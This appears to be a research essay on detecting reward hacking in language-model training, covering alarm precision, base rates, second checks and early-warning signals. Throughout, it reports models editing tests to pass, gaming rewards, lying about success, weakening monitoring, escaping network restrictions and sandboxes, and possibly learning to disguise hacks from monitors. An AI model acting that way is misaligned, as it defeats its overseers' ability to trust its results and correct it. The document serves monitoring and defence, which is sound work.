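Hacking can be rare among rollouts and still be nearly certain to occur in a run. If one rollout in 10,000 hacks, independently of the others, a run with 51,200 rollouts has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one hack. Anthropic's training figures show the same pattern. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, a monitor flagged it for gaining access it wasn't meant to have. At those rates, a million episodes would include about 100 in which the model escaped onto the internet.

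Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a review of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, across thousands of environments. The reviewers saw "some instances" of the model editing or deleting tests to pass, but the card gives no rate.

The closest figure for the share of tasks with a usable loophole comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026 the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. The true share could be lower, because some of these problems aren't loopholes, or higher, because Anthropic says its detectors miss some flawed environments.

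The evidence on how often training runs lead to hacking is limited to individual cases. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and it added excessive caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company also says it detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack only late in training. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many comparable runs had no hacking.

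| Event | Share of rollouts | Share of tasks | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hacking | 0.01–0.2% for certain exploits in one model's training | Over 10% of one developer's environments flagged, partly for other faults | Probably close to 100% for large runs |
| Hacking becomes dominant | Doesn't apply | Unknown | Unknown |
| A new kind of hack appears | Doesn't apply | Unknown | Unknown, with a few known cases |

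Deng and colleagues found that the starting hack rate alone doesn't determine when hacking takes over, so counting hacks in the untrained model can't fill these gaps.

Evaluators have published many more figures, but for finished models. Rogero collects several from 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Transluce, a research group, examined real coding sessions for models that lied about their success or weakened monitoring, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of them. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model, on 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan.

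Much of this spread comes from the choice of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, and far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. *Reward Hacking*, another page of the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. That is nearly 200 times its highest training rate above, though the two figures count different behaviour. Test designers often choose tasks that tempt a model to cheat, so hack rates on these tests are poor estimates of the rate in ordinary training.

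The hacking rate also depends on the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models the same training in an environment with a loophole, then tested them on a separate set of programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 coding model had a hacking rate of 41%, up from 4% before training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model reached 17%.

If nearly every large run contains some hacking, an alarm for "any hacking" is almost always right, even if it goes off at step 1 of every run. This is because the precision of an always-on alarm equals the base rate. A team would then want an alarm for rarer events, such as one exploit spreading from 0.1% of rollouts to half of them, or a new kind of hack.

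Changing the event also changes the controls, because runs with a low, steady level of known hacks now count as healthy. An alarm that reacts to the first hack would falsely flag nearly all of them, so detection and false-alarm rates from tests where the healthy runs contained no hacking don't apply here.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A precision of 27% means that about three alarms in four are false, but it can still be right to act on all of them. That depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the probability of hacking once the alarm has gone off. If the team ignores the alarm, its expected loss is p times the cost of a miss. If it acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when:

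p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of hacking after the alarm, which equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Substituting and rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio itself:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With a base rate of 2% and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio threshold for acting is 49 × 1/20 = 2.45. The example alarm's ratio is 18, so the team should act. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 50, and the team should ignore the same alarm.

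If half of all runs hack, the likelihood ratio needed to justify acting falls to 0.05. When the alarm doesn't fire, the likelihood ratio is 0.105 (it stays silent in 10% of hacking runs and 95% of healthy ones). That is still above the threshold, so the team should act on every run. With these costs, the alarm changes the decision only when the base rate is between about 0.3% and 32%. Many planted-exploit tests have base rates above that range.

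The rule also helps to set the alarm's threshold. In the earlier hypothetical test with 20 hacking runs and 20 controls, the strict threshold caught 65% of hacking runs with 5% false alarms, and the middle one caught 90% with 20%. The strict threshold is the better choice, even though the middle one's likelihood ratio of 4.5 is above 2.45. Loosening the threshold from strict to middle adds 25 points of detection and 15 points of false alarms, so the added alarms have a likelihood ratio of only 25/15, or 1.7, and aren't worth acting on. The expected loss per 100 runs is about 19 at the strict threshold and 24 at the middle one, in units of one false alarm. If the base rate were 10%, the middle threshold would be better.

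The harm from a miss should include only what the response would have prevented, so it is small when the alarm comes too late for the response to help much. A response that does less harm when the alarm is false lowers the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example alarm doesn't justify stopping a run if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. It does justify an hour of reading rollouts if a miss does 500 times as much harm as losing that hour, since the threshold is then about 2.

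Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A false alarm that staff can explain quickly takes each of them less than half an hour, while one they can't explain causes more disruption by pausing the model.

All of this assumes that people keep taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he thought studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device whose alarms were wrong half the time. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives and left flawed ones in training longer than they should have. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of real alarms, a 90% detection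 rate falls to 63% in practice.

### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged runs can greatly raise precision. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first alarm and its errors are independent of the first alarm's. Of the 67 flagged runs in every 1,000, it confirms about 16 of the 18 that hack and two or three of the 49 that don't, so about 87% of the confirmed alarms are real. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by both likelihood ratios (18 × 18 = 324) gives the same result, since odds of 324 to 49 are about 87%.

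Requiring a run to fail both checks lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%. The team can use a slow, expensive second check because it is needed for only 67 runs instead of 1,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, two checks raise the precision to only 24%, and a third independent check would raise it to 85%.

The main weakness is that the two checks may not be independent. The second check has to clear the healthy runs that the first one wrongly flagged, but whatever caused those false alarms may trigger the second check too. The table assumes that 2% of runs involve hacking and that the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms.

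| Share of false alarms that the second check also flags | False alarms left per 1,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 2.5 | 87% |
| 20% | 9.8 | 62% |
| 50% | 24.5 | 40% |
| 100% | 49 | 25% |

Entropy and KL divergence would make a poor pair of checks, because large gains made without hacking can set off both. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether the flagged solutions pass tests not used in training.

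To measure the overlap, a team has to apply the second check to control runs that set off the first alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, collecting 20 such runs takes about 400 controls. Few teams could run that many, so the 87% will usually be an assumption.

Developers already check their training data in stages. For Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b* of the online summary, Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which an internal feature linked to a concept such as deception was unusually active, at the 99th percentile. It then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. A percentile rule flags a fixed share of transcripts whether or not anything is wrong. If such a rule flags 1% of transcripts and the behaviour occurs in 0.2%, at most a fifth of the flagged transcripts can contain it, and the later stages have to filter out the rest.

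In the Opus 5 review, Claude Opus 4.8 summarised the transcripts, various Claude models read about 400 in full, and a human examined noteworthy claims. Models from one family may share blind spots with each other and with the model they are reviewing. Their false alarms and misses would then be correlated, but Anthropic gives no figures showing how strongly.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the detection rate, as the threshold varies. A ROC curve can't show precision, because precision depends on the base rate. The table gives precision and recall at different thresholds for the hypothetical test with 20 hacking runs and 20 controls, first at the test's own base rate and then at 2%.

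| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision if 50% of runs hack | Precision if 2% of runs hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict | 5% | 65% | 93% | 21% |
| Middle | 20% | 90% | 82% | 8% |
| Loose | 45% | 95% | 68% | 4% |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2% |

The ROC curve, with its area of 0.91, is identical in both cases because it uses only the false-alarm rate and recall. The precision-recall curve goes from good to poor, and its baseline also changes. A random alarm follows the diagonal of a ROC plot at any base rate, but on a precision-recall plot it gives a flat line at the base rate. A precision-recall curve therefore can't be interpreted without the base rate. A precision of 8% is about four times what chance would give if 2% of runs hack, but far below chance if half do.

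The 100% precision in the top row is the highest on the curve but has the least evidence behind it. It comes from 20 control runs that raised no alarms. As the calculation for small samples showed, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. At a base rate of 2%, a 14% false-alarm rate would make the precision 5.5%.

This problem is much worse when hacking is rare. If a signal detects 90% of the runs that hack, half of its alarms will be real when its false-alarm rate is 1.8% and 2% of runs hack. If only one run in 1,000 hacks, the false-alarm rate has to be 0.09%. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 control runs with no alarms. At 49 GPU-hours each, those runs would take around 18 times the computing time used for the whole SimHack dataset.

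Researchers who publish a test should therefore give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at each threshold, along with the number of runs. Readers can then work out the precision for their own base rate, which they can't do from the test's precision figure alone.

### When the base rate is uncertain or changes

With the base rate unknown, the honest thing is to give precision over a range. For the alarm with 90% detection and 5% false alarms:

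| Base rate | Precision | Precision after an independent second check | Chance of hacking if the first alarm stays quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 62% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 9.5% |

Uncertainty about the base rate doesn't matter if a team would make the same decision at every rate it considers plausible. For example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, acting on the alarm is right at any base rate from 0.5% to 10%.

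A team that wants a single precision should average the base rates, not the precisions. If it thinks base rates of 0.5% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 5.25%, and the precision at that rate is 50%. Averaging the two precisions instead gives about 37%, which is too low because an alarm is itself some evidence that the base rate is high.

The base rate of hacking also changes over time. When a developer repairs its environments, the base rate falls, and its alarm becomes less precise even though the alarm itself has not changed. New environments raise the base rate, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than its systems could vet them. More capable models might raise or lower the rate, since Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether they hack more often.

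The share of runs that set off the alarm gives a rough check on the base rate, b, because it equals f + (d − f) × b, where f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. It would be 6.7% at a base rate of 2% and 13.5% at 10%. Over 50 runs, that means three or four alarms versus about seven. This difference is too small to detect reliably, and a change in the false-alarm rate could also produce it. Following up every alarm and inspecting a random sample of runs without alarms is slower, but it gives an estimate of the base rate that doesn't depend on the alarm being right.

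## Does a precursor beat simply counting hacks?

A team that has a checker for an exploit can run it on every rollout that training already produces and count the hits. A precursor signal is worth adding only if it warns earlier or more reliably than this count, which is harder than it sounds when the exploit is known.

### How early a count gives warning

Suppose a model hacks in 0.1% of its rollouts and each step has 256 of them. The chance that a step contains at least one hack is:

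1 − 0.999^256 ≈ 23%

Over ten steps, the chance of finding at least one hack is 92%. If the odds of hacking grow by about 5% a step, as in the earlier model with g = 0.05, the hack rate takes about 138 steps to climb from 0.1% to 50%. A perfect checker would therefore almost always find a hack more than 120 steps before the rate reaches 50%.

A single hack is a poor trigger for an alarm, because nearly every large run probably contains some. A better rule might be to raise the alarm when ten consecutive steps contain 12 hacks. If the hack rate stays at 0.1%, ten steps contain about 2.6 hacks on average, and fewer than 1% of 400-step runs would set off the alarm, provided that hacks occur independently. If the rate grows as above, the alarm would go off around step 36, at a hack rate of about 0.6% and about 100 steps before onset. The probe of Beigi and colleagues gave 40 steps of warning.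 That figure comes from real training and a different onset rule, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but the probe isn't obviously better than counting.

The starting rate hardly affects this warning. With n rollouts a step, a growing hack should turn up for the first time when its rate is about g/n. From there to a 50% hack rate takes:

lead of the first hack ≈ ln(n/g) ÷ g

This holds for any hack that starts out rarer than g/n, so a one-in-a-million hack gives as much warning as a one-in-10,000 hack. The amount of warning depends far more on how fast the hack grows than on how rare it is at the start.

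| Growth in log-odds per step (g) | Rollouts per step (n) | Lead of the first hack over a 50% hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 256 | 171 steps |
| 0.10, as in the HealthBench lexical run | 256 | 78 steps |
| 0.23, as for "midnight" and "forgotten" | 128 | 27 steps |

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model has sampled, so a hack has to appear in the rollouts before training can make it more common. To warn earlier than a checker that catches every hack, a precursor would have to change before the model samples its first hack.

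The probe probably did not beat a simple count of hacks. Beigi and colleagues show the model's reasoning on one problem at four points in training. At step 40 the model already wrote a class that counts as equal to anything, which passes the leaky tests without solving the task. This happened 84 steps before the probe score crossed its threshold and 124 steps before sustained hacking. One example doesn't show how common such hacks were at step 40, but a count might have given an earlier warning than the probe. The probe also needs much the same labels as a count, because its score comes from questions about solutions that pass the leaky tests and fail the complete ones. Each reading requires three written answers per solution, graded by two other language models.

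### Hacks too rare to count

The best case for a precursor comes from EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment. For four of its exploit types, covering 62 problems, about 4,000 attempts per checkpoint produced no exploits until checkpoint 25, when the rate was about 0.1%, or roughly four exploits. The rate was 4% at checkpoint 44 and 33% at checkpoint 76, so counting exploits gave between 19 and 51 steps of warning before the combined rate for these types passed 10%.

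EleutherAI's importance-sampling method ranked all the types correctly by about step 14. Its results don't include a count for comparison, but one can calculate the best AUROC a count could have reached. At that point in training, four of the eight types in the exploit-trained model had no exploits yet. Six of the eight later passed 10%, so at least two of those six would have had a count of zero. A zero at best ties with the control models, which limits the count's AUROC to about 0.83, against 1.00 for importance sampling.

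The advantage is real in this experiment, but it may come from as few as two types that took off later and still had a count of zero at that point. Drawing more samples might have turned up exploits in those types sooner and reduced the advantage. The importance-sampling estimates were also erratic. For the four late types, the estimated rate fell from 74 per million at checkpoint 6 to about 0.09 per million at checkpoint 15, while the count was zero at both.

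### Where the checker fails

A checker counts only the exploits its designers thought of. Beigi and colleagues copied a model that was already hacking and closed two of its three loopholes. Sixty steps later, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one they left open. A checker for the two closed loopholes would have shown hacking almost disappear.

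Some side effects of hacking can be measured without knowing the exploit. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in its forest stories, "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, because the model was writing a different kind of story. But rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, changed almost nothing else. A probe might also work on new exploits. The activation probes of Beigi and colleagues still identified high probe scores on exploit types left out of the fitting, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but only with directions taken from step 200, after hacking had become dominant.

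A checker can also flag honest answers. If it wrongly flags 1% of rollouts and the true hack rate is 0.1%, each step of 256 rollouts has about 2.6 false flags and 0.26 true ones, so only one flag in 11 marks a real hack. Counting can still work if the error rate is steady. Ten steps would normally contain about 26 false flags, and an alarm set at 50 flags per ten steps would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of 400-step runs. In the growing run, it would go off around step 50, about 14 steps later than with a perfect checker, and still leave about 88 steps of warning.

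Counting hacks relies on the checker's error rate staying steady. If the style of the model's honest answers changes and the checker starts to flag 2% of them, ten steps contain 51 flags and the alarm goes off without any hacking. A precursor that doesn't share the checker's errors could be a useful second check.

When a task takes many actions, the checker may lack the evidence it needs. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent attempts at evaluation tasks. The agents did legitimate work first and exploited a flaw partway through, so neither a scan of the starting state nor a check of the final answer would catch the exploit. The ordinary records almost never showed whether the exploit had affected the reward. Counting hacks in such an environment requires extra logging while the agent works.

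A count of hacks can stop being useful if it affects the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that if a monitor is built into the reward, the model may learn to disguise its hacks. Anthropic says it modified a classifier for its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

### The starting hack rate as a forecast

An even simpler baseline needs no training. Researchers sample the untrained model, measure how often it hacks, and predict an earlier onset when the rate is higher.

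Prime Intellect tested this in May 2026 as part of a broader argument that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards. In one of its six kinds of experiment, runs differed only in which hidden word earned a reward.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
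| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The starting rate predicted the order perfectly. Prime Intellect adds that each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The estimate of three to five steps rests on three words, one of which began above 50%. The flattening doesn't fit the table, because "Tuesday" started half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. Prime Intellect also concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. One word, "Tuesday", supports this, since it had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still climbing.

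In the same experiments, the starting rate alone did not determine when a word reached the 50% mark. Depending on the scoring changes described earlier, "silver" reached it anywhere between step 38 and step 77, although the prompts were identical and the word was presumably equally common at the start of each run.

Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible task and the hidden word compete for influence over each update. When the model can still improve at the task, the task has more influence. When the task reward is already at its maximum or out of reach, the hidden word has little competition. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made hacking worse because it also made the visible task harder.

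A similar-looking result may have a different cause. When told not to write about metals, the model reached the 50% mark at step 41 instead of step 64. The instruction may have made "silver" more common from the start, as Prime Intellect hints. If so, the starting rate would explain the change. Measuring how often "silver" appeared under each prompt before training would show whether this happened.

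Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate could go with a much later onset. They also saw one starting model reach 50% at very different times depending on the order of the puzzles, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

| | Prime Intellect | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between runs | The rewarded word | The starting model or the training recipe |
| Reward for a hack | Added to the task reward | The same as for a correct answer |
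| Model size | About 1 billion parameters | 0.6 and 4 billion parameters |
| Evidence per setting | One figure per word | Ten runs for each main test recipe |

The two results fit together in the odds model, where the starting rate determines how far the hack rate has to rise and g determines how fast it rises. A model that starts at 1% with g = 0.03 takes about 153 steps to reach 50%. One that starts at 0.1% with g = 0.06 hacks a tenth as often at first but reaches 50% in about 115 steps. Prime Intellect's word comparison kept the model, prompt and recipe fixed, so differences in timing came mostly from the starting rate. Deng and colleagues also varied factors that change the speed.

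*Countdown-Code* gives a third case, in which models solve arithmetic puzzles and can edit either the puzzle or its test. Two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated. These models all still began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero. Two later peaked at 80–90%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed near zero.

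However, starting rates that are all "near zero" can still differ greatly. With g = 0.05, a model that starts at 0.5% reaches the 50% mark 78 steps before one that starts at 0.01%, yet a sample of 100 responses from either would probably contain no hacks. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. In all three small models, hacking began earlier with 10% or 20% cheating examples than with 5%. If more cheating examples raise the starting rate, this result agrees with Prime Intellect's order.

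The starting rate is therefore a fair baseline for comparing runs of one recipe that differ only in the exploit, but a poor one for comparing models or recipes. It also gives every seed of a recipe the same forecast. A precursor measured during training has to do better than both a forecast made at step 0 and the current hack count.

### Usable lead

A lead is useful only if someone can act within it:

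usable lead = lead time − steps that pass between the alarm and the response

The 4-billion-parameter runs of Deng and colleagues took about 3.8 minutes a step, so a 40-step lead lasts about two and a half hours. If a reviewer checks for alarms every 12 hours, the average wait is six hours, or 94 steps, and the reviewer sees the alarm 54 steps too late on average. With the 100-step lead from counting hacks, the reviewer would have six steps to spare. An automatic pause would keep nearly all of either lead.

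In Prime Intellect's runs, the share of responses containing "silver" rose from near zero to half in roughly 20 steps. A 100-step run took about half an hour, so the rise took about six minutes, and only an automatic intervention could act that quickly.

A precursor can also give less warning after a first repair. When Beigi and colleagues closed two loopholes for the model that was already hacking, its ability to explain the remaining exploit began to rise only 12 to 17 steps before it started using that exploit more.

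A saved checkpoint limits the damage from a late alarm, because the team can return to it and lose only the training steps since then. In its three-day rollback of Mythos Preview, Anthropic returned to a point before the model had learned the behaviour, and it changed the environments before resuming training. Without that change, the rollback would have done little more than delay the behaviour. In the model with g = 0.05, a run restarted from a checkpoint with a 1% hack rate would be back at 50% in 92 steps.

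The checkpoint also has to be early enough. Beigi and colleagues' model kept its high probe score after 80 steps of honest reward and then returned to hacking in 22 steps, so a low hack rate alone doesn't make a checkpoint safe. A precursor can help the team choose a checkpoint even if it never beats the count as an alarm. If a probe score began to rise 60 steps before the first counted hacks, the team could go back to a checkpoint from before that rise. Beigi and colleagues copied their model after hacking began, so whether an earlier checkpoint would be slower to start hacking remains untested.

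Stopping training a little too early may not lose much performance. Deng and colleagues measured how often the model wrote correct code without hacking before onset, as if a team had stopped training when hacking emerged. The four puzzle orderings that nearly doubled the time to onset raised this rate by only 4.7% in relative terms.

### Acting on an alarm hides whether it was right

If a team stops a run when the alarm goes off, it never learns whether that run would have hacked. Suppose 20 of 100 runs would hack, and the alarm detects 90% of them but also goes off in 5% of the others. It then goes off in 18 runs that would have hacked and four that would not.

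| | Every run continues | The team stops every run with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that visibly hack | 20 of 100 | 2 of 78 |
| Apparent detection rate | 90% | 0% |
| Apparent precision | 82% | No data |

In the right-hand column, the only visible hacking is what the alarm missed, so a good alarm looks useless. If the team instead counts every stopped run as a success, even an alarm that goes off at random has 100% precision. Repairing the environment causes a similar problem, because if no hacking follows, the team can't tell whether the repair worked or the alarm was false.

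The simplest remedy is to log alarms during test runs, let each run finish as planned, and look at the alarms only afterward. This is practical with small models and planted exploits, where a model that ends up hacking does little harm and the team can discard it.

In production, a team can let a random share of flagged runs continue. It can also preserve the main run by copying the model at the alarm, then repairing the environment for the original while the copy keeps training under the old reward. Beigi and colleagues made seven such copies of one checkpoint, so the method is workable. For a 4-billion-parameter model of the kind Deng and colleagues trained, 100 extra steps would take about 25 GPU-hours.

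The continued copy needs strict containment, which means, at a minimum, no internet access and no route to the developer's other systems. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. Another language model simulated the result of every tool call in those tests, so the actions had no real effect.

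The runs that continue have to be chosen at random. If reviewers choose, they may stop the runs that look most dangerous and continue those they consider false alarms, which would make the alarm's precision look too low. If a random quarter continues, each continued run represents four flagged runs. In the example, if five or six of the 22 flagged runs continue and four or five of them hack, multiplying by four gives about 18 true alarms. Adding the two visible misses gives about 20 hacking runs, of which the alarm caught 18, so the estimate recovers the 90% detection rate.

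One round of this gives only a rough answer. If five runs continue and four hack, the estimated precision is 80%, but the 95% interval extends from about 28% to over 99%.

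## What have published tests of early-warning signals found?

Four published tests have measured how early a signal warned of reward hacking, or how closely a detector could date it. Beigi and colleagues report that their probe gave about 40 steps of warning. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports warnings a median of three checkpoints before quality declines. Wang and colleagues built a log-reading agent that dated six onsets with a total error of 120 steps. *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a report on a personal blog, claims warnings 700 to 2,800 steps ahead with no false alarms.

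These figures can't be ranked because each test compares a different signal with a different event. None of the four tests counts false alarms on complete control runs.

### What the signals measure

Beigi and colleagues' probe score measures an ability they call PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. It has three parts: judging whether a solution really does the task, predicting whether a flawed test will accept it, and working out how a solution could pass without doing the task. They showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked one question about each part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 5, and the probe score is the share of hacks for which all three answers earned at least a 4. In an audit of 600 graded examples, human annotators agreed with the two models 92% of the time on whether a grade should be high or low.

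Asking the model directly revealed more than reading its reasoning did. About a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked never appeared in the reasoning it wrote during training. At step 40, the model's written reasoning described the hacks as correct solutions 82% of the time and admitted they were wrong 11% of the time. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. A monitor that searches for admissions of cheating would therefore have found few early in training, when a warning is most useful.

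The Evaluator Stress Test of Akter and colleagues applies when a language model judges the answers. A good answer should keep its score if someone changes only its layout. For each answer, the test makes five versions with a new format and the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes five more with reworded content and the same format, and the judge scores them all. Each sensitivity is the original score minus the average score of the rewritten versions:

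G = format sensitivity ÷ (format sensitivity + content sensitivity)

The test flags an answer when G is above 0.6. In one example, a clear summary had a format sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15, so G was 0.35 and the summary passed. A repetitive answer full of bullets and headers had sensitivities of 0.31 and −0.12, so G was about 1.6. The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, but G falls outside that range whenever rewording raises the score, because content sensitivity is then negative. If rewording had raised this answer's score by 0.35, G would have been about −8, and the test would have passed one of the worst answers unless the code corrects for negative values.

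The stress test catches only exploits that depend on format. It caught 11% to 18% of the answers that contained confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. Akter and colleagues therefore combine it with two other detectors, one of which tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with human ratings. That detector caught 67% to 71% of the same answers. But it needs human ratings throughout training, which seems to conflict with the paper, which describes a monitor that needs human labels only for calibration.

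Wang and colleagues' agent is a language model that does not rely on a single signal. It has tools for reading the training log, checking for common judge biases, running its own Python code and keeping track of hypotheses. It usually compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down the training steps where it spread. If no guess holds up, it can finish without raising an alert. A full investigation cost about five cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code running Opus.

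Chauhan borrows a signal from ecology and climate science. Suppose the hack rate fluctuates around a stable level, and let x be its distance from that level:

x at the next step = a × x now + noise

Let a be the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step. When a is close to 0, the disturbance disappears almost at once. At 0.7 it takes about two steps to halve, and at 0.95 about 14. As a system approaches a tipping point, a rises towards 1 and disturbances last longer, which researchers call critical slowing down. The correlation between neighbouring readings, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, gives an estimate of a. Chauhan removes the trend from the hack rate at each of five levels of problem difficulty, calculates this autocorrelation, and raises a warning when it passes 0.7.

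### What each lead is measured from

Beigi and colleagues define the start of sustained hacking as the first checkpoint where at least 25% of rollouts hack at two evaluations in a row. How much warning the probe gives depends on the alarm threshold. When the probe's score was near 0.55, hacking began within about 20 steps. Near 0.35 it began within about 40 steps, and near 0.15 it took more than 60. An alarm set at 0.15 would give at least 20 more steps of warning than one set at 0.35, but it would probably go off in every run, because an honest model in this study also scores roughly 0.15.

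The paper averages its curves over runs but doesn't give the number of runs. Readers can't work it out from the 200 pre-onset checkpoints used to compare the probe with the current hack rate. Those could come from little more than one run up to step 164 if the researchers saved a checkpoint at every step, or from about 24 runs if they saved one every 20 steps. Without the number of runs or the spread between them, readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 40 steps.

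Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models under 32 conditions (four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges) and sampled answers at ten checkpoints in each. They measured lead time as the number of checkpoints between the detector's alarm and the point where the model's win rate with human raters fell below 50%. Hacking may have been under way for some time by then. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last. The alarm went off at checkpoint 4, when the correlation had already fallen by 0.15, about two-thirds of the total decline. The detector therefore gave advance warning of the drop in win rate, but hacking had probably already begun.

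An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), listed detection latency, the time from the onset of hacking to its detection, among its metrics. If a detector reacts two checkpoints after onset and raters notice the damage three checkpoints after that, the detector has a latency of two checkpoints and, under the later definition, a lead of three.

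Three details make the median of three checkpoints hard to interpret:

- The protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms there, but the two worked examples went off at checkpoints 3 and 4. If those alarms used a baseline calculated from later checkpoints, they relied on hindsight.
- The human labels cover 1,200 pairs of answers. If these are all the labels and are spread evenly, each condition has about four pairs per checkpoint, and a win rate based on four pairs has a standard error of about 25 percentage points.
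- In the experiments on repairing training, the models that received no repair had an average win rate of 52.1%. This is above the 50% line, so some conditions may never have crossed it. The paper doesn't say how many did.

Wang and colleagues' agent reads finished logs, so it is measured by its dating errors rather than by lead time. Its best version was 4, 7 and 16 steps late in three runs, 5 and 6 steps early in two, and 82 steps late in the gradual format run. The format run accounts for about two-thirds of the total error, although the agent's date for it, step 383, lies inside the reference interval. If only the steps outside the reference intervals are counted, the six errors total 11 steps.

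Chauhan compares four ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 10,000 steps. No hacking appeared at the two easiest difficulty levels under any of them. The table shows the onset steps at the other three levels, but Chauhan gives no rule for identifying them.

| What earns the reward | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) | Onsets warned | Reported lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
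| The final answer | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 1 of 3 | 700 |
| Each reasoning step | Never | Never | 8,000 | 1 of 1 | 2,600 |
| A mix of the two | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 3 of 3 | 1,833 |
| A mix that changes with difficulty | 5,000 | Never | Never | 1 of 1 | 2,800 |

Overall, the signal warned of six of the eight onsets. When only the final answer earned a reward, its one successful warning was at level 4. It missed level 5, where hacking began earliest and became most common, at 50.6%.

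It isn't clear whether these onsets come from real training. The only run in this experiment that Chauhan explicitly calls real lasted 50 steps, too short to contain an onset at step 1,100. The compute required doesn't rule out real training. Another experiment in the same report used about 96 GPU-hours for 24 runs of 3,000 steps, and at that rate four runs of 10,000 steps would take about 53 GPU-hours. But a simulation could also have produced the onsets, and one built around a tipping point would show critical slowing down by design. Until the source of the data is clear, the leads are only a hypothesis about language-model training.

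### Do the signals beat simpler ones?

Wang and colleagues' agent locates the onset of reward hacking far more accurately than the simplest alternative, an alarm at the same step in every run. Even when chosen with knowledge of all six onsets, the best fixed step (any from 116 to 301) has a total error of 964 steps, compared with 120 for the agent. The worst of the Claude Code detectors, which ran Haiku, had a total error of 420. The agent clearly responds to what happens in each run, which has not been shown for the probe or the stress test in single runs.

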